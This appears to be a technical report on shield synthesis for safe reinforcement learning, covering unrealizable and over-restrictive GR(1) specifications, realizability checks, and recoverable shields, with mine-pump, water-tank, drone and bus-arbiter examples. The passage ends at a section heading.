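# Unrealizable and over-restrictive specifications in shield synthesis

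## What a shield does and how its specification can fail

A shield is a runtime component that sits between an agent and its environment. It allows an action only if the agent can still satisfy a formal specification afterwards, whatever the environment does, and it blocks or replaces all other actions. Engineers compute the shield before the agent starts, using the specification and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the environment.

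Roderick Bloem and others first proposed shields for reactive systems, which are programs and circuits that run without end and respond to a stream of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to learning agents. Shields are attractive because the safety argument depends on the specification and the abstraction, both of which people write, rather than on what the agent has learned. Some specifications are impossible for any shield to enforce. Others are so restrictive that a shield can enforce them only by stopping the agent from doing its job.

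### The agent and the shield

Most of the work described here uses reinforcement learning, which runs in steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximize over time. To learn what actions do, the agent has to try them, including harmful ones. Designers can subtract reward for harmful actions, but Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't guarantee the agent will avoid them, even after training.

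A shield placed before the agent's choice gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding. It suits learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, including versions of widely used ones such as Proximal Policy Optimization and deep Q-learning.

A post-posed shield checks each action after the agent chooses it. It passes safe actions to the environment unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. This works even with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But when the shield replaces an action during training, it is unclear which of the two actions should be credited with the reward. Koenighofer and colleagues advise crediting the action that the shield chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected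 action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Under either treatment, the shield has to stay in place after training because the agent's final policy may still contain unsafe choices. They also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

In both placements, the shield tests whether an action is certain to lead to a state in the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can satisfy the specification whatever the environment does (the next section explains how to compute it). An action is safe if it passes this test and unsafe otherwise, even if any violation would come much later.

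A hot-water tank in the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues shows that this test can rule out an action because of what could happen seconds later. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring it to 100. If the outflow is actually a full litre per second, opening the valve at 94 is harmless, but the shield still blocks it because the abstraction allows for full inflow with no outflow.

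### Writing the rules

Specifications of this kind describe runs. A run is an infinite sequence of steps, and at each step every variable is either true or false. The usual notation is linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

- X p ("next"): p is true at the following step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.

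The combination GF p means that, from any point in the run, p is true at some later step. Y p ("yesterday") holds if p was true at the previous step.

A safety property, such as "the tank never overflows", is one whose violations can always be detected in a finite run. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, or to keep happening, and no finite run can refute it. Koenighofer and colleagues class "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, since any failure is evident after 30 minutes. Without the deadline it is a liveness property, because the drone could still reach its target later, however long it has already taken.

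The environment and the system, meaning the agent together with its shield, play a game in rounds. In each round, the environment sets the inputs, then the system sees them and sets the outputs. In some models the agent moves first, which is harder for the system because it must choose its outputs before it sees the current inputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it against every environment behaviour that the assumptions allow, and unrealizable otherwise. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case, even when the environment is something without intentions, such as water or gas.

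Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, worked out this game for a restricted class of specifications called Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification has the form

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ)

The left side holds the assumptions, the rules the environment is taken to obey. The right side holds the guarantees, the rules the shielded system must satisfy. Each side has initial conditions (θ), step rules that relate one step to the next (ρ), and goals (J) that must come true again and again. The environment's step rules may restrict the next inputs but not the next outputs, because the environment moves first. This restricted form greatly reduces the computation needed. For arbitrary temporal logic formulas, synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, whereas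 for GR(1) it is polynomial in the number of states. According to *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language built on GR(1), the class still covers most well-known patterns for temporal rules.

Taken literally, the implication lets a system satisfy it by making an assumption fail. Bloem and colleagues give an example with one input x and one output y. The environment must keep x true at every step and must make x and y equal again and again. The system must keep y equal to x at every step and must make y false again and again. A system that always sets y to the opposite of x breaks its own step rule, but it satisfies the implication because the environment can never make x and y equal. To rule this out, Bloem and colleagues use a strict reading, under which the system must keep its step rules for as long as the environment has kept its own. The example then becomes unrealizable,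 as it should. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a case that the strict reading does not rule out, in which the system forces an assumption to fail by never giving any grants.

### The mine pump

Researchers have used mine pump control as a test case since the 1980s. Water collects in a shaft and a pump removes it, but running the pump when methane is present risks an explosion. From here on, this report uses the version in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025), which also builds on the strict reading. The inputs are highwater and methane, and the only output is pump.

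| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | G(highwater → X pump) | After a step with high water, the pump is on at the next step. |
| Guarantee 2 | G(methane → X ¬pump) | After a step with methane, the pump is off at the next step. |
| Assumption 1 | G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater) | Two consecutive pumping steps clear high water at the next step. |
| Assumption 2 | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | High water and methane never coincide. |

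All four are step rules. The specification has no initial conditions and, so far, no recurring goals.

The specification is realizable because Assumption 2 keeps the two guarantees from applying at once. The winning strategy is to pump after high water, stay off after methane, and do either after a step with neither. Assumption 1 isn't needed here, but it matters if the specification also requires the water to go down. When neither high water nor methane has occurred in the previous step, a conventional controller would make one fixed choice, such as "off", whereas a shield leaves the choice to the agent, which can then pump ahead of time while electricity is cheap.

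### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a maintenance engineer adds the rule G pump so that the pump never seizes up from standing still, and a colleague adds GF ¬pump so that the motor rests again and again. These guarantees are unsatisfiable because no run can meet both, whatever the environment does. Contradictions like this are easy to introduce when rules come from several people or from a prose document. When Bloem and colleagues wrote a GR(1) specification for the arbiter of a bus standard published by the chip designer ARM, they found that the standard left many aspects of the arbiter undefined. ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version of the GR(1) specification.

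Rules can look contradictory and still be satisfiable. For example, G(highwater → X pump) and G(highwater → X ¬pump) both hold in any run in which the water is never high. But a shield does not control the water, so it cannot rely on such a run occurring.

The mine pump shows the same gap without assumption 2. A run through a dry mine free of gas still satisfies both guarantees, but the environment can now make highwater and methane true at the same step. Guarantee 1 then requires the pump to be on at the next step, and guarantee 2 requires it to be off. This is a deadlock, a state in which the specification permits no action. The specification is therefore satisfiable but unrealizable. Bloem and colleagues recall two early attempts to synthesize programs from temporal rules that checked only for satisfiability and ignored the adversary. When no safe action exists, no shield can be computed.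 Koenighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements in that case, if possible.

An environment can also win without causing a deadlock. Consider a specification that omits assumption 2, gives methane priority so that guarantee 1 applies only to high water without methane, and adds the recurring goal GF ¬highwater. Every state then permits some action, but an environment that holds both inputs true forever keeps the pump off and the water high. The system violates the goal without making an identifiable mistake at any step. Georgescu and colleagues describe a similar defeat, in which methane never clears, as possible under the original assumptions. This seems to be a slip, because under assumption 2 permanent methane means that there is never any high water to clear.

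Unrealizable specifications like these usually come from unstated assumptions. The engineer assumes that gas and flooding never coincide in the mine, or that gas eventually disperses, and writes rules that depend on this without including it in the specification. Adding the missing assumption makes the specification realizable, but the assumption may still be false in the real shaft. If high water and methane do coincide there, the specification leaves the shield's behaviour undefined. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn of assumptions that engineers write mainly to obtain realizability, with little regard to how the environment behaves. Their example is again a bus arbiter. It must eventually grant every request and must grant nothing while it is inactive, so it cannot meet both requirements if the environment switches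 it off permanently. Assuming that the arbiter is always active makes the specification realizable, but the assumption fails if someone switches the arbiter off.

An over-restrictive shield, by contrast, exists and is safe, but blocks behaviour that the task needs. Suppose the designers keep both assumptions but drop guarantee 1, leaving drainage to the agent, which earns reward for it. They also replace guarantee 2 with a stricter rule, G(pump → X ¬methane), which forbids the pump from being on at the step before methane arrives, because the pump takes a step to spin down. In the abstraction, methane can arrive at any step without warning, so the only safe action in any state is to leave the pump off. The specification is realizable, and the shield prevents every explosion, but the mine floods because the agent can never run the pump.

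In this case the abstraction is too coarse. If gas in the real shaft always passes through a detectable warning level first, the designers can add an input for that level and an assumption that it always precedes methane. The shield can then allow pumping whenever the sensors detect neither the warning level nor methane. Two true-or-false inputs are a crude model of a mine. The pump controller simulated in *Temporal Property-driven Design Space Exploration with Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) has one methane threshold for stopping the pump, another for restarting it, and separate thresholds for high and low water. A coarse abstraction does harm because it must include everything the real environment might do, and any behavior it includes beyond that gives the environment more ways to win. Koenighofer and colleagues concede that the worst-case view, which treats improbable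 and likely events alike, may be overly conservative.

A realizability check catches contradictory guarantees and missing assumptions before the agent acts, but it does not catch a specification that keeps the pump from ever running. Bloem and colleagues report that, in their experience, mistakes in a specification become apparent at once, because either the specification is unrealizable or the resulting system behaves nonsensically, although finding the cause is much harder. But they were synthesizing whole circuits, whose behaviour came entirely from the specification. When a shield is used with a learning agent, a pump that stays off may be mistaken for a sign that the agent has not yet learned to run it.

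## Checking whether any shield exists

A realizability check computes the winning region and then tests whether every run can start inside it. For a specification that has only step rules, like the mine pump's, the check computes this region by crossing states off a list. Researchers call the underlying contest a safety game because the system wins by staying out of bad states forever.

### The safety game

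A state of the game records the current inputs and outputs and any history that the rules refer to. Alshiekh and colleagues build these states by pairing two automata (finite machines that read a run step by step), one that tracks the specification and one that tracks the abstraction. In their hot-water tank example, the pairing gives 602 states.

As before, the environment moves first in each round and keeps to the assumptions. An output is legal if it satisfies the step rules among the guarantees. The algorithm has four steps:

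1. Start with all states.
2. Remove each state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system without a legal output.
3. Remove each state in which the environment has a move after which every legal output leads to a state already removed.
4. Repeat step 3 until it removes nothing.

The states that remain form the winning region. Let Pre(X) be the set of states from which the system can answer every permitted input with a legal output that leads into X. Applying Pre repeatedly, starting from the set of all states, gives smaller and smaller sets until some set W satisfies W = Pre(W). This W is the largest set that Pre leaves unchanged, called the greatest fixpoint of Pre and usually written νX. Pre(X).

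Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann (2018) prove in *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* that an algorithm of this kind divides the states exactly between the two players. If the algorithm removes a state in round k, the environment can force a violation from that state within k steps. The environment's move there leads to a state removed in an earlier round, and this repeats until the game reaches a state removed in round 1, where the system has no legal output. If a state remains after every round, the system can answer any input by moving to another remaining state, and can do so forever. The running time grows linearly with the number of transitions.

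Koenighofer and colleagues show the rounds on a map for a delivery drone flying in wind. Round 1 removes the cells from which the wind can force the drone into a building in one step, and rounds 2 and 3 remove those from which it can do so in two and three steps. The drone must choose a direction before the wind acts, so Pre(X) must require a single action that works whatever the wind does. The order of moves doesn't matter for the mine pump, because the previous step's inputs alone determine which pump settings are legal.

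A shield exists if and only if, for every initial input that the assumptions permit, the system has an initial output that satisfies its initial conditions and puts the first state inside the region. If even one permitted initial input has no such output, no shield exists, however many states the region contains.

If the test succeeds, the shield allows any legal action that is certain to lead to a state in the region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so a shield that starts there always has an action to offer, as long as the assumptions about the environment hold. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must. For any blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and where taking the action carries some probability of a later violation, whatever the agent does afterwards.

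The condition on the next state matters in the stricter mine specification from the previous section, which forbids the pump from being on at the step before methane arrives. Switching the pump on breaks no rule itself, but round 1 removes every state in which the pump is on, because methane may follow. Georgescu and colleagues state both conditions in their text, but their formula for the shield omits the one on the next state. Under the stricter specification, a shield built from that formula would let the agent start the pump and reach a state from which the environment can force a violation. The omission does no harm in their own mine pump example, as the following calculation shows.

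### The mine pump in sixteen states

Assumption 1 refers to the pump's previous setting, so this game has 16 states, one for each combination of four true-or-false values: high water, methane, pump, and previous pump.

Under assumption 2, round 1 removes the four states with both high water and methane, because the two guarantees conflict there. Round 2 removes nothing, since assumption 2 prevents the environment from moving into those states. The other 12 states form the winning region. Assumption 2 applies from the first step, so every run starts inside the region and a shield exists.

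The water is high in four of the 12 states, and the only allowed action there is to pump. Another four have methane, and the only allowed action is to keep the pump off. The remaining four have neither high water nor methane, so the agent may pump or keep the pump off. Every allowed action leads to one of the 12 states, so leaving out the condition on the next state changes nothing here.

Without assumption 2, the region empties in four rounds:

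| Round | States removed | Removed | Left | Why they go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High water and methane together | 4 | 12 | The two guarantees demand opposite pump settings. |
| 2 | All others, except those with the pump on both now and at the previous step | 9 | 3 | Assumption 1 does not apply, so the environment can make both inputs true. |
| 3 | Of the remaining three, the one with methane | 1 | 2 | Guarantee 2 turns the pump off, which leads to a state that went in round 2. |
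| 4 | The last two, which have no methane | 2 | 0 | The environment can bring methane, which leads to a state that went in round 2 or 3. |

The three states that survive round 2 do so because of assumption 1. Two consecutive pumping steps keep the water from being high at the next step, so a pump that never stopped would prevent high water and methane from coinciding. But when methane appears, guarantee 2 forces the pump to stop, which removes this protection. From either of the last two states, the environment can bring methane at the first step, which forces the pump off at the second. It can then bring high water and methane together at the third step, leaving no legal pump setting at the fourth.

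An engineer who only wanted to know whether a shield exists could have stopped after round 1, because without assumption 2 a run can start with both inputs true. The later rounds show that no other starting state would help. The conflicting guarantees are obvious in a specification this small, but in a longer one an empty region does not identify them, so engineers have to look for an unrealizable core.

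### Recurring goals

Crossing off states in this way does not work for recurring goals. In the earlier variant without assumption 2, methane has priority and `highwater` must be false infinitely often (GF ¬highwater). Every state has a legal output, so the safety game keeps all 16 states, even though the environment can prevent the goal from being met.

Finding this defeat takes two nested computations. The inner one starts with the states in which the goal holds, adds those from which the system can force the goal in one step, then in two, and continues until there are no new states to add. The result is a least fixpoint, written μ. The outer computation repeats the inner one on a shrinking set of states, each time counting a visit to the goal only if the system can move on from there to a state in the current outer set. It stops when the outer set no longer changes.

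For this variant, the outer set shrinks from 16 states to 11, then 4, then 1, then none. The 11 are the states from which the system can guarantee at least one step without high water, counting the present step. Eight of them have no high water. Two have high water, but the pump has already run for two steps, so the water will be down at the next step. The last has high water, no methane and a pump that has just come on, and needs one more pumping step to bring the water down. The system can guarantee two steps without high water from only four states, and three steps from only one. It can't guarantee four from any state, so no shield can keep the goal achievable.

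GR(1) specifications can also have recurring assumptions, and these add a third layer. With m recurring assumptions Jᵢᵉ and n recurring goals Jⱼˢ, the winning region is the largest solution of

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (Jⱼˢ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬Jᵢᵉ ∧ Pre(X)) ]

for j = 1, …, n, where Zₙ₊₁ means Z₁ and ⋁ᵢ combines the sets obtained for each assumption.

*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) describes a robot that illustrates what each layer does. The robot moves along a track and must visit a loading zone at one end and an unloading zone at the other, again and again. At each step it can move one position or stay put, and wind can push it one position either way. The recurring assumptions require the wind to blow in each direction again and again.

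- The innermost layer, X, covers waiting. A headwind can hold the robot in place, but a headwind that never turned would violate an assumption, so the robot may wait for as long as it lasts.
- The middle layer, Y, covers progress. Whenever the headwind drops, the robot gets closer to its current target, and it can do this only finitely many times before it arrives.
- The outer layer, Z, covers repetition. On reaching one zone, the robot must be able to set off for the other, and then back again.

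In the mine, the environment can keep methane present, just as a headwind can keep the robot in place. Georgescu and colleagues extend their mine pump with a recurring goal and add the assumption GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), which requires methane to be absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. Adding this assumption to the variant above brings every state back into the region. Requiring only single methane-free steps would not be enough, because methane could then return at every second step and the pump would never run for the two consecutive steps needed to clear the water.

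If a specification has no recurring assumptions, the formula does not need its innermost layer. If it also has no recurring goals, the formula reduces to the one for the safety game.

### What the check costs

GR(1) synthesis is polynomial-time, as Georgescu and colleagues and others describe it, only when running time is measured against the number of states. In their 2011 paper on GR(1), Bloem and colleagues show that the nested fixpoint needs on the order of n·m·N² evaluations of Pre, where N is the number of possible assignments to all the variables. With k true-or-false variables, N is 2ᵏ, so the mine pump's four variables give 16 states, but 40 variables give more than a trillion. The running time is therefore exponential in the length of the specification, as Bloem and colleagues also note.

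Run naively, three nested loops over sets of up to N states take on the order of N³ evaluations of Pre. Starting the innermost loop from the result it reached in the previous pass of the outer loop reduces this to N². Maderbacher and Bloem point out that a single evaluation of Pre does not take constant time. Tools usually store a set of states as one compact diagram and apply Pre to the whole set at once, which can make large games manageable but does not change the worst case.

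The doubly exponential running time for full linear temporal logic comes from two translations in the classical method, each of which can cause an exponential increase in size. The first turns the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states for the same input. The second converts this automaton into one with a single next state for each input, which the method needs to play the game. No algorithm can avoid the double exponential in general, because the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in doubly exponential time. If a formula of length n took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, a formula of length 10 would take a 309-digit number of steps.

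GR(1) avoids both translations because the engineer writes the rules in a form that already determines the next state. Rules that depend on history need extra variables, such as the mine pump's previous-pump bit, and these enlarge N.

All of these algorithms always finish because the number of states is finite. They may not finish if the rules refer to unbounded integers or real numbers. Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem note that GR(1) synthesis over infinitely many states is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Engineers who want a guaranteed answer have to use a finite abstraction or restrict the rules they write.

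### What the verdict depends on

The game contains only the moves that the abstraction gives the environment, so either verdict depends on them. An abstraction with moves that the real environment lacks can empty the region. In the hot-water tank, the inflow through an open valve is never less than the outflow, so the shield can always stop the level from falling by opening the valve in time. Suppose a cautious modeller lowers the minimum inflow to zero. The environment can now drain a litre per second whether or not the valve is open, and a tank that starts with 50 litres runs dry in 50 seconds. The check eventually removes every state from the region and reports that no shield exists, although the real tank is as controllable as before. Koenighofer and colleagues give a more common example. Sensors fail occasionally, but a model in which they always fail is too pessimistic to yield a useful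 shield. An "unrealizable" verdict is therefore a reason to check whether the real environment could make the moves that win the game.

The check can also be too optimistic. Alshiekh and colleagues count every game state in which the environment has departed from the abstraction as a win for the system. This is reasonable when computing a shield, which only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, but a "realizable" verdict therefore guarantees nothing about other environments. Their shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, which is safe only if the inflow never exceeds the modelled maximum. If the real pipe can deliver 3 litres per second, the level can reach 102 litres and the tank overflows. Likewise, the fixpoint computation does not test whether assumption 2 holds in the real mine.

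Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most shields assume known dynamics, which designers seldom have. Estimating these dynamics from data introduces statistical errors, and in their experiments a shield computed from single best estimates of the transition probabilities could violate its safety requirement. They instead use sets of probabilities that contain the true values with high confidence. The safety guarantee then holds with the same confidence, provided the data come from the environment in which the agent will act.

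Testing can't replace the realizability check, because a shield that never runs out of safe actions in testing may still do so later. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim, Corsi and colleagues studied a simulated robot that used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light, to steer around obstacles. Their shield blocked collisions and, to prevent loops, also banned the robot from repeating a recent action in nearly the same position. It banned more actions when it had a longer memory or used a coarser grid to decide whether two actions counted as the same. With a memory of 100 steps and a grid setting of 3, the shield ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the same memory and a grid setting of 30, it never ran out during testing, but the realizability check showed that it still could.

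The same experiments show why a shield that passes the check still needs testing. Kim and colleagues added a shield with a verified configuration to an agent that had no access to the lidar readings. The agent collided in 78% of runs without the shield and in about 1% with it. They attribute the remaining collisions to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings and expect additional lidar sensors to prevent them. The check had shown that a safe action existed for every possible sensor reading, but it had not tested whether the readings would reveal every obstacle.

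As Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) point out in *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, a system that makes an assumption fail still counts as correct, so a "realizable" verdict does not mean that the system can meet its guarantees while the assumptions hold. The innermost layer of the GR(1) formula allows such wins by accepting any state from which the system can keep a recurring assumption false forever. The robot cannot influence the wind, so it can only wait in such states. But if an assumption depends on what the system does, as with the arbiter that never gives grants, the system can cause the failure. The check reports "realizable" in both cases, so an engineer has to examine separately whether the system's outputs can make a recurring assumption fail.

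## Shields that cannot promise recovery or a valid correction

The realizability check determines whether any shield can enforce the rules, but designers often need more. They may want the shield to hand back control soon after a correction, or need the correction to be a number, such as a valve setting, when the check covered only true and false values. Either requirement can be impossible to meet even when the specification is realizable.

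### Handing back control

*Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) restates the requirements that Bloem and others set for the first shields in 2015. The shield must enforce the specification for any controller, and it may not interfere until the controller sends an unsafe output, which the paper calls a wrong output. The shield is k-stabilizing if it deviates from the controller for at most k consecutive steps after each wrong output. The limit matters because the controller usually does useful things that the specification omits, such as keeping traffic moving.

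One example is a pair of traffic lights at a crossing. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. Suppose both lights are red and the controller wrongly outputs green for both. If the shield gives green to the second road and the controller's next output is green for the first, the shield must deviate again to insert a red step. If the shield keeps both lights red, it can accept the controller's next output, and the deviation lasts one step. The choice is difficult because the shield must make it before the controller produces its next output.

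For some specifications, no choice is good enough. Suppose a drone patrols four waypoints, A, B, C and D, in order around a square. At each step it may stay or fly to a neighbouring corner, but it may not cross the diagonal. The rule is realizable because the drone can always stay put. A planner on the ground sends the next waypoint at each step and assumes that the drone obeys. One command arrives corrupted, and a drone at A receives an order to fly to C. The shield must choose A, B or D without knowing which of them the planner intended:

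- If it chooses A, the planner may have intended B and may send C next.
- If it chooses B, the planner may have intended D and may send D again.
- If it chooses D, the planner may have intended B and may send B again.

In each case, the next command is to fly to the corner diagonally opposite the drone, so the shield must deviate again. This can continue forever because, wherever the drone goes, the planner can choose the opposite corner without breaking the rule from the position it assumes. Synthesis treats the controller as an adversary and must allow for this sequence of commands, so no value of k is large enough.

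### The drone mission

Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, a paper first presented in 2016, describe this problem on a map with 15 waypoints. A human operator gives a drone high-level orders, and a planner turns them into waypoints. The shield enforces six rules:

1. Fly only between directly connected waypoints.
2. Do not stay where communication is unreliable.
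3. Leave a restricted zone within two steps.
4. Do not visit locations on an adversary's path more than once in any three steps.
5. Visit certain waypoints within seven steps of a report from a ground sensor.
6. Return to the landing site within ten steps when the battery is low.

In one scenario, the planner orders the drone to stay at waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone. The shield sends it to waypoint 15 to satisfy rule 3. The planner still plans from waypoint 12 and next orders the drone to 13. Waypoint 13 has no direct connection to 15, so the shield sends the drone to 14 instead. If the operator now wants the drone back at 12, the shield has to send it through 15 again. A single correction can therefore lead to an endless deviation, and no k-stabilizing shield exists.

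Humphrey and colleagues propose the admissible shield. Where a shield can guarantee recovery whatever the controller does, an admissible shield guarantees it in the fewest steps. Elsewhere, it chooses a correction that allows the fastest recovery if later inputs and controller outputs are favourable. It does not guarantee that every deviation ends, but it still enforces every safety rule at every step and leaves the controller's outputs unchanged until one is wrong.

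The argument for admissible shields is that recovery is likely because the operator and planner are not trying to defeat the shield. In the square, at most one of the planner's three legal commands at each step prevents recovery, but a harmless routine can include that command every time. If the planner circles the square and the shield always moves the drone towards the planner's last waypoint, the drone can stay one corner behind forever. If the drone waited one step at its corner, the planner would come within reach from the other side. But waiting is worse if the planner stops, so the definition of an admissible shield permits either choice. Designers who know the controller's habits should therefore test recovery against them.

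### How synthesis decides, and what it costs

The synthesis algorithm adds to the safety game the goal that the recovery phase end infinitely often. If the shield can force this, it can end each recovery phase within a fixed number of steps, because the game has finitely many states. Otherwise, the algorithm for admissible shields keeps the forcing strategy in states where one exists. For the remaining states, it computes a strategy as if the shield could also choose the inputs and the controller's outputs.

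The shield has no information about the controller's intended behavior, so the game has to track every state the controller might be in. The worst-case running time is exponential in the number of states of the specification. It does not depend on the size of the controller, because the controller is not an input to the algorithm.

The table gives results for the 15-waypoint map. The recovery column shows the number of steps within which the shield can recover if the controller cooperates.

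| Rules | States | Recovery steps | Time, shield after the planner | Time, shield before the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 12 s | 0.01 s |
| 1 to 4 | 23 | 5 | 28 s | 0.92 s |
| 1, 2, 3 and the first sensor in rule 5 | 100 | 6 | 307 s | 12.48 s |
| 1 and 6 | 115 | 7 | 690 s | 1.6 s |

Synthesis took between 0.52 and 17 seconds on a map with 8 waypoints, and up to 238 seconds on one with 31. None of the published timings is for all six rules together.

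The last column comes from the 2017 paper, in which Könighofer and colleagues placed the shield before the operator. With preemptive shielding, every choice starts from the drone's real position, so there is no deviation to recover from. They used a faster computer, but their times also cover the extra shields needed to explain each restriction to the operator. Most learning agents also observe the real state before each action, so a correction does not leave them acting on the wrong state. The problem can return if an agent commits to several steps in advance.

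In the same paper, Könighofer and colleagues tested nine sets of rules for the ARM bus arbiter. Six had k-stabilizing shields, with k between 2 and 5, which took 0.1 to 325 seconds to synthesize. The other three had none, but they did have admissible shields, which took 66 to 786 seconds to compute. Size does not explain the difference, since a set with 18 states had a 5-stabilizing shield while one with 12 states had no k-stabilizing shield. The 12-state set added one rule to three that together had a 2-stabilizing shield.

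The number of states also doesn't reliably predict synthesis time. One specification with 14 states took 168 seconds, while another with 259 states took 39 seconds, because an error in the first leaves many more possibilities for the controller's intended behavior. Designers can reduce synthesis time by letting the shield stop trying to recover if a second error occurs before it has recovered from the first. For the 14-state specification, this reduced the time to 5.4 seconds. Even a shield that recovers quickly can violate a liveness property that the controller satisfied by itself. The 2017 paper addresses this problem with an extension.

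### Corrections with no matching number

If an output is a number, each true-or-false signal in the game stands for a constraint on that number. A combination of signals can satisfy the specification even though no number satisfies all the constraints.

Wu, Wang and colleagues give an example from an engine controller in *Shield Synthesis for Real*. The output μ measures the error in the air-fuel ratio. In power mode, |μ| must be below 0.2. After a switch from power to normal mode, it must be below 0.02. The shield works with two signals, "below 0.2" and "below 0.02". Suppose the engine has just switched to normal mode and both signals are false. Only the second rule applies, so a shield that changes as few signals as possible makes "below 0.02" true and leaves "below 0.2" false, which no value of μ can satisfy.

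The shield could reject this combination while running and try another. But it must respond within the same clock cycle, the next combination may also be impossible, and designers generally cannot limit the number of attempts in advance. Wu and colleagues therefore check compatibility during synthesis:

1. A solver tests which combinations of constraints have a solution in real numbers.
2. The algorithm forbids the shield from producing any output combination without a solution.
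3. It also identifies combinations that the shield can never receive, either because they contradict each other or because they would require time to run backwards. The shield needs no response to these.
4. It solves the game again with these changes.

When a constraint involves both inputs and outputs, the solver checks that for every input value, some output value satisfies the constraint. If the shield cannot win the new game, the specification is realizable for independent Boolean signals but not for the numbers they represent.

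The check was fast on small specifications. Wu and colleagues synthesized shields for 13 specifications with 3 to 23 states, including engine, drone and blood glucose control, in 0.08 to 1.15 seconds each. At run time, the shields took less than a microsecond when no correction was needed and less than half a millisecond when one was. The shields kept the output smooth by choosing values close to the recent average.

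Wu and colleagues handle linear constraints over real numbers. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of numbers and constraints. Its method translates a numerical specification into one with only true-or-false variables, which is realizable exactly when the original is. The translation groups the environment's inputs by which combinations of signals the system can still produce in response. It requires an algorithm that can decide any statement of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …" in the chosen arithmetic.

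A faster version of the translation ignores any input that gives the system more options than some other input. This leaves the verdict unchanged but can make the shield more restrictive. In one example, the input is 0 and the agent proposes an output of 2. This breaks no rule, but the shield from the faster translation may replace it with −1.

Rodríguez and colleagues report that their method takes an average of 0.157 milliseconds to compute a numerical output, against 0.557 for the earlier method. This seems to overstate the gain, because the figures for the earlier method match the sum of two times that Wu and colleagues list as alternatives, one for predicting a value from recent ones and the other for calling the solver. These times average 0.27 and 0.29 milliseconds, so the new method is less than twice as fast as either.

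The existence of a shield can also depend on whether the variables are integers or real numbers. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an integer input x and an integer output y. If x is below 2, y must be above 1 at the next step. If x is at least 2, y must be below x at the same step. When x is 1 and then 2, no integer y satisfies both rules at the second step, because y must lie strictly between 1 and 2. Over the real numbers, a system that always outputs 1.5 satisfies both rules. Rounding an actuator's settings to whole numbers could therefore make a shield impossible.

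### Continuous states and actions

Robots need shields that handle continuously varying positions and speeds. Kim and colleagues checked realizability for their lidar robot across every sensor reading and everything the shield's memory could contain. Such a check may never finish if there is no limit on how far back the rules can refer. They avoided this by assuming that the robot's next position follows exactly from its current position and action. They also limited how far back the rules could refer and divided positions into a finite number of regions.

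They give no running time for the check and acknowledge that it may be too cautious because it includes states the shielded robot can never reach. Computing corrections in real time also remained an open problem. Their shield searched for the safe action closest to the agent's choice and used any other safe action if the search ran out of time. Choosing the closest action raised the success rate of the agent without lidar readings from 47% to 69%.

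*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) instead divides a continuous state space into cells and solves a safety game on them. Calculating exactly which cells can be reached from each cell is hard for complex dynamics, so the tool estimates this from simulations. Simulations can miss a possible transition, so this method does not give the same proof of safety as an exact game. Smaller cells improve precision but need more storage, so the tool converts the finished shield into a decision tree to save space.

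A shield can also restrict the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that such a shield is realizable if it is non-blocking. A non-blocking shield permits at least one set of action probabilities at the start, and every set it permits is certain to lead to a state where it again permits at least one. This must hold for all transition probabilities the model allows. Designers can therefore show that the shield will always permit at least one set by checking one step at a time.

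## Finding the rules that conflict

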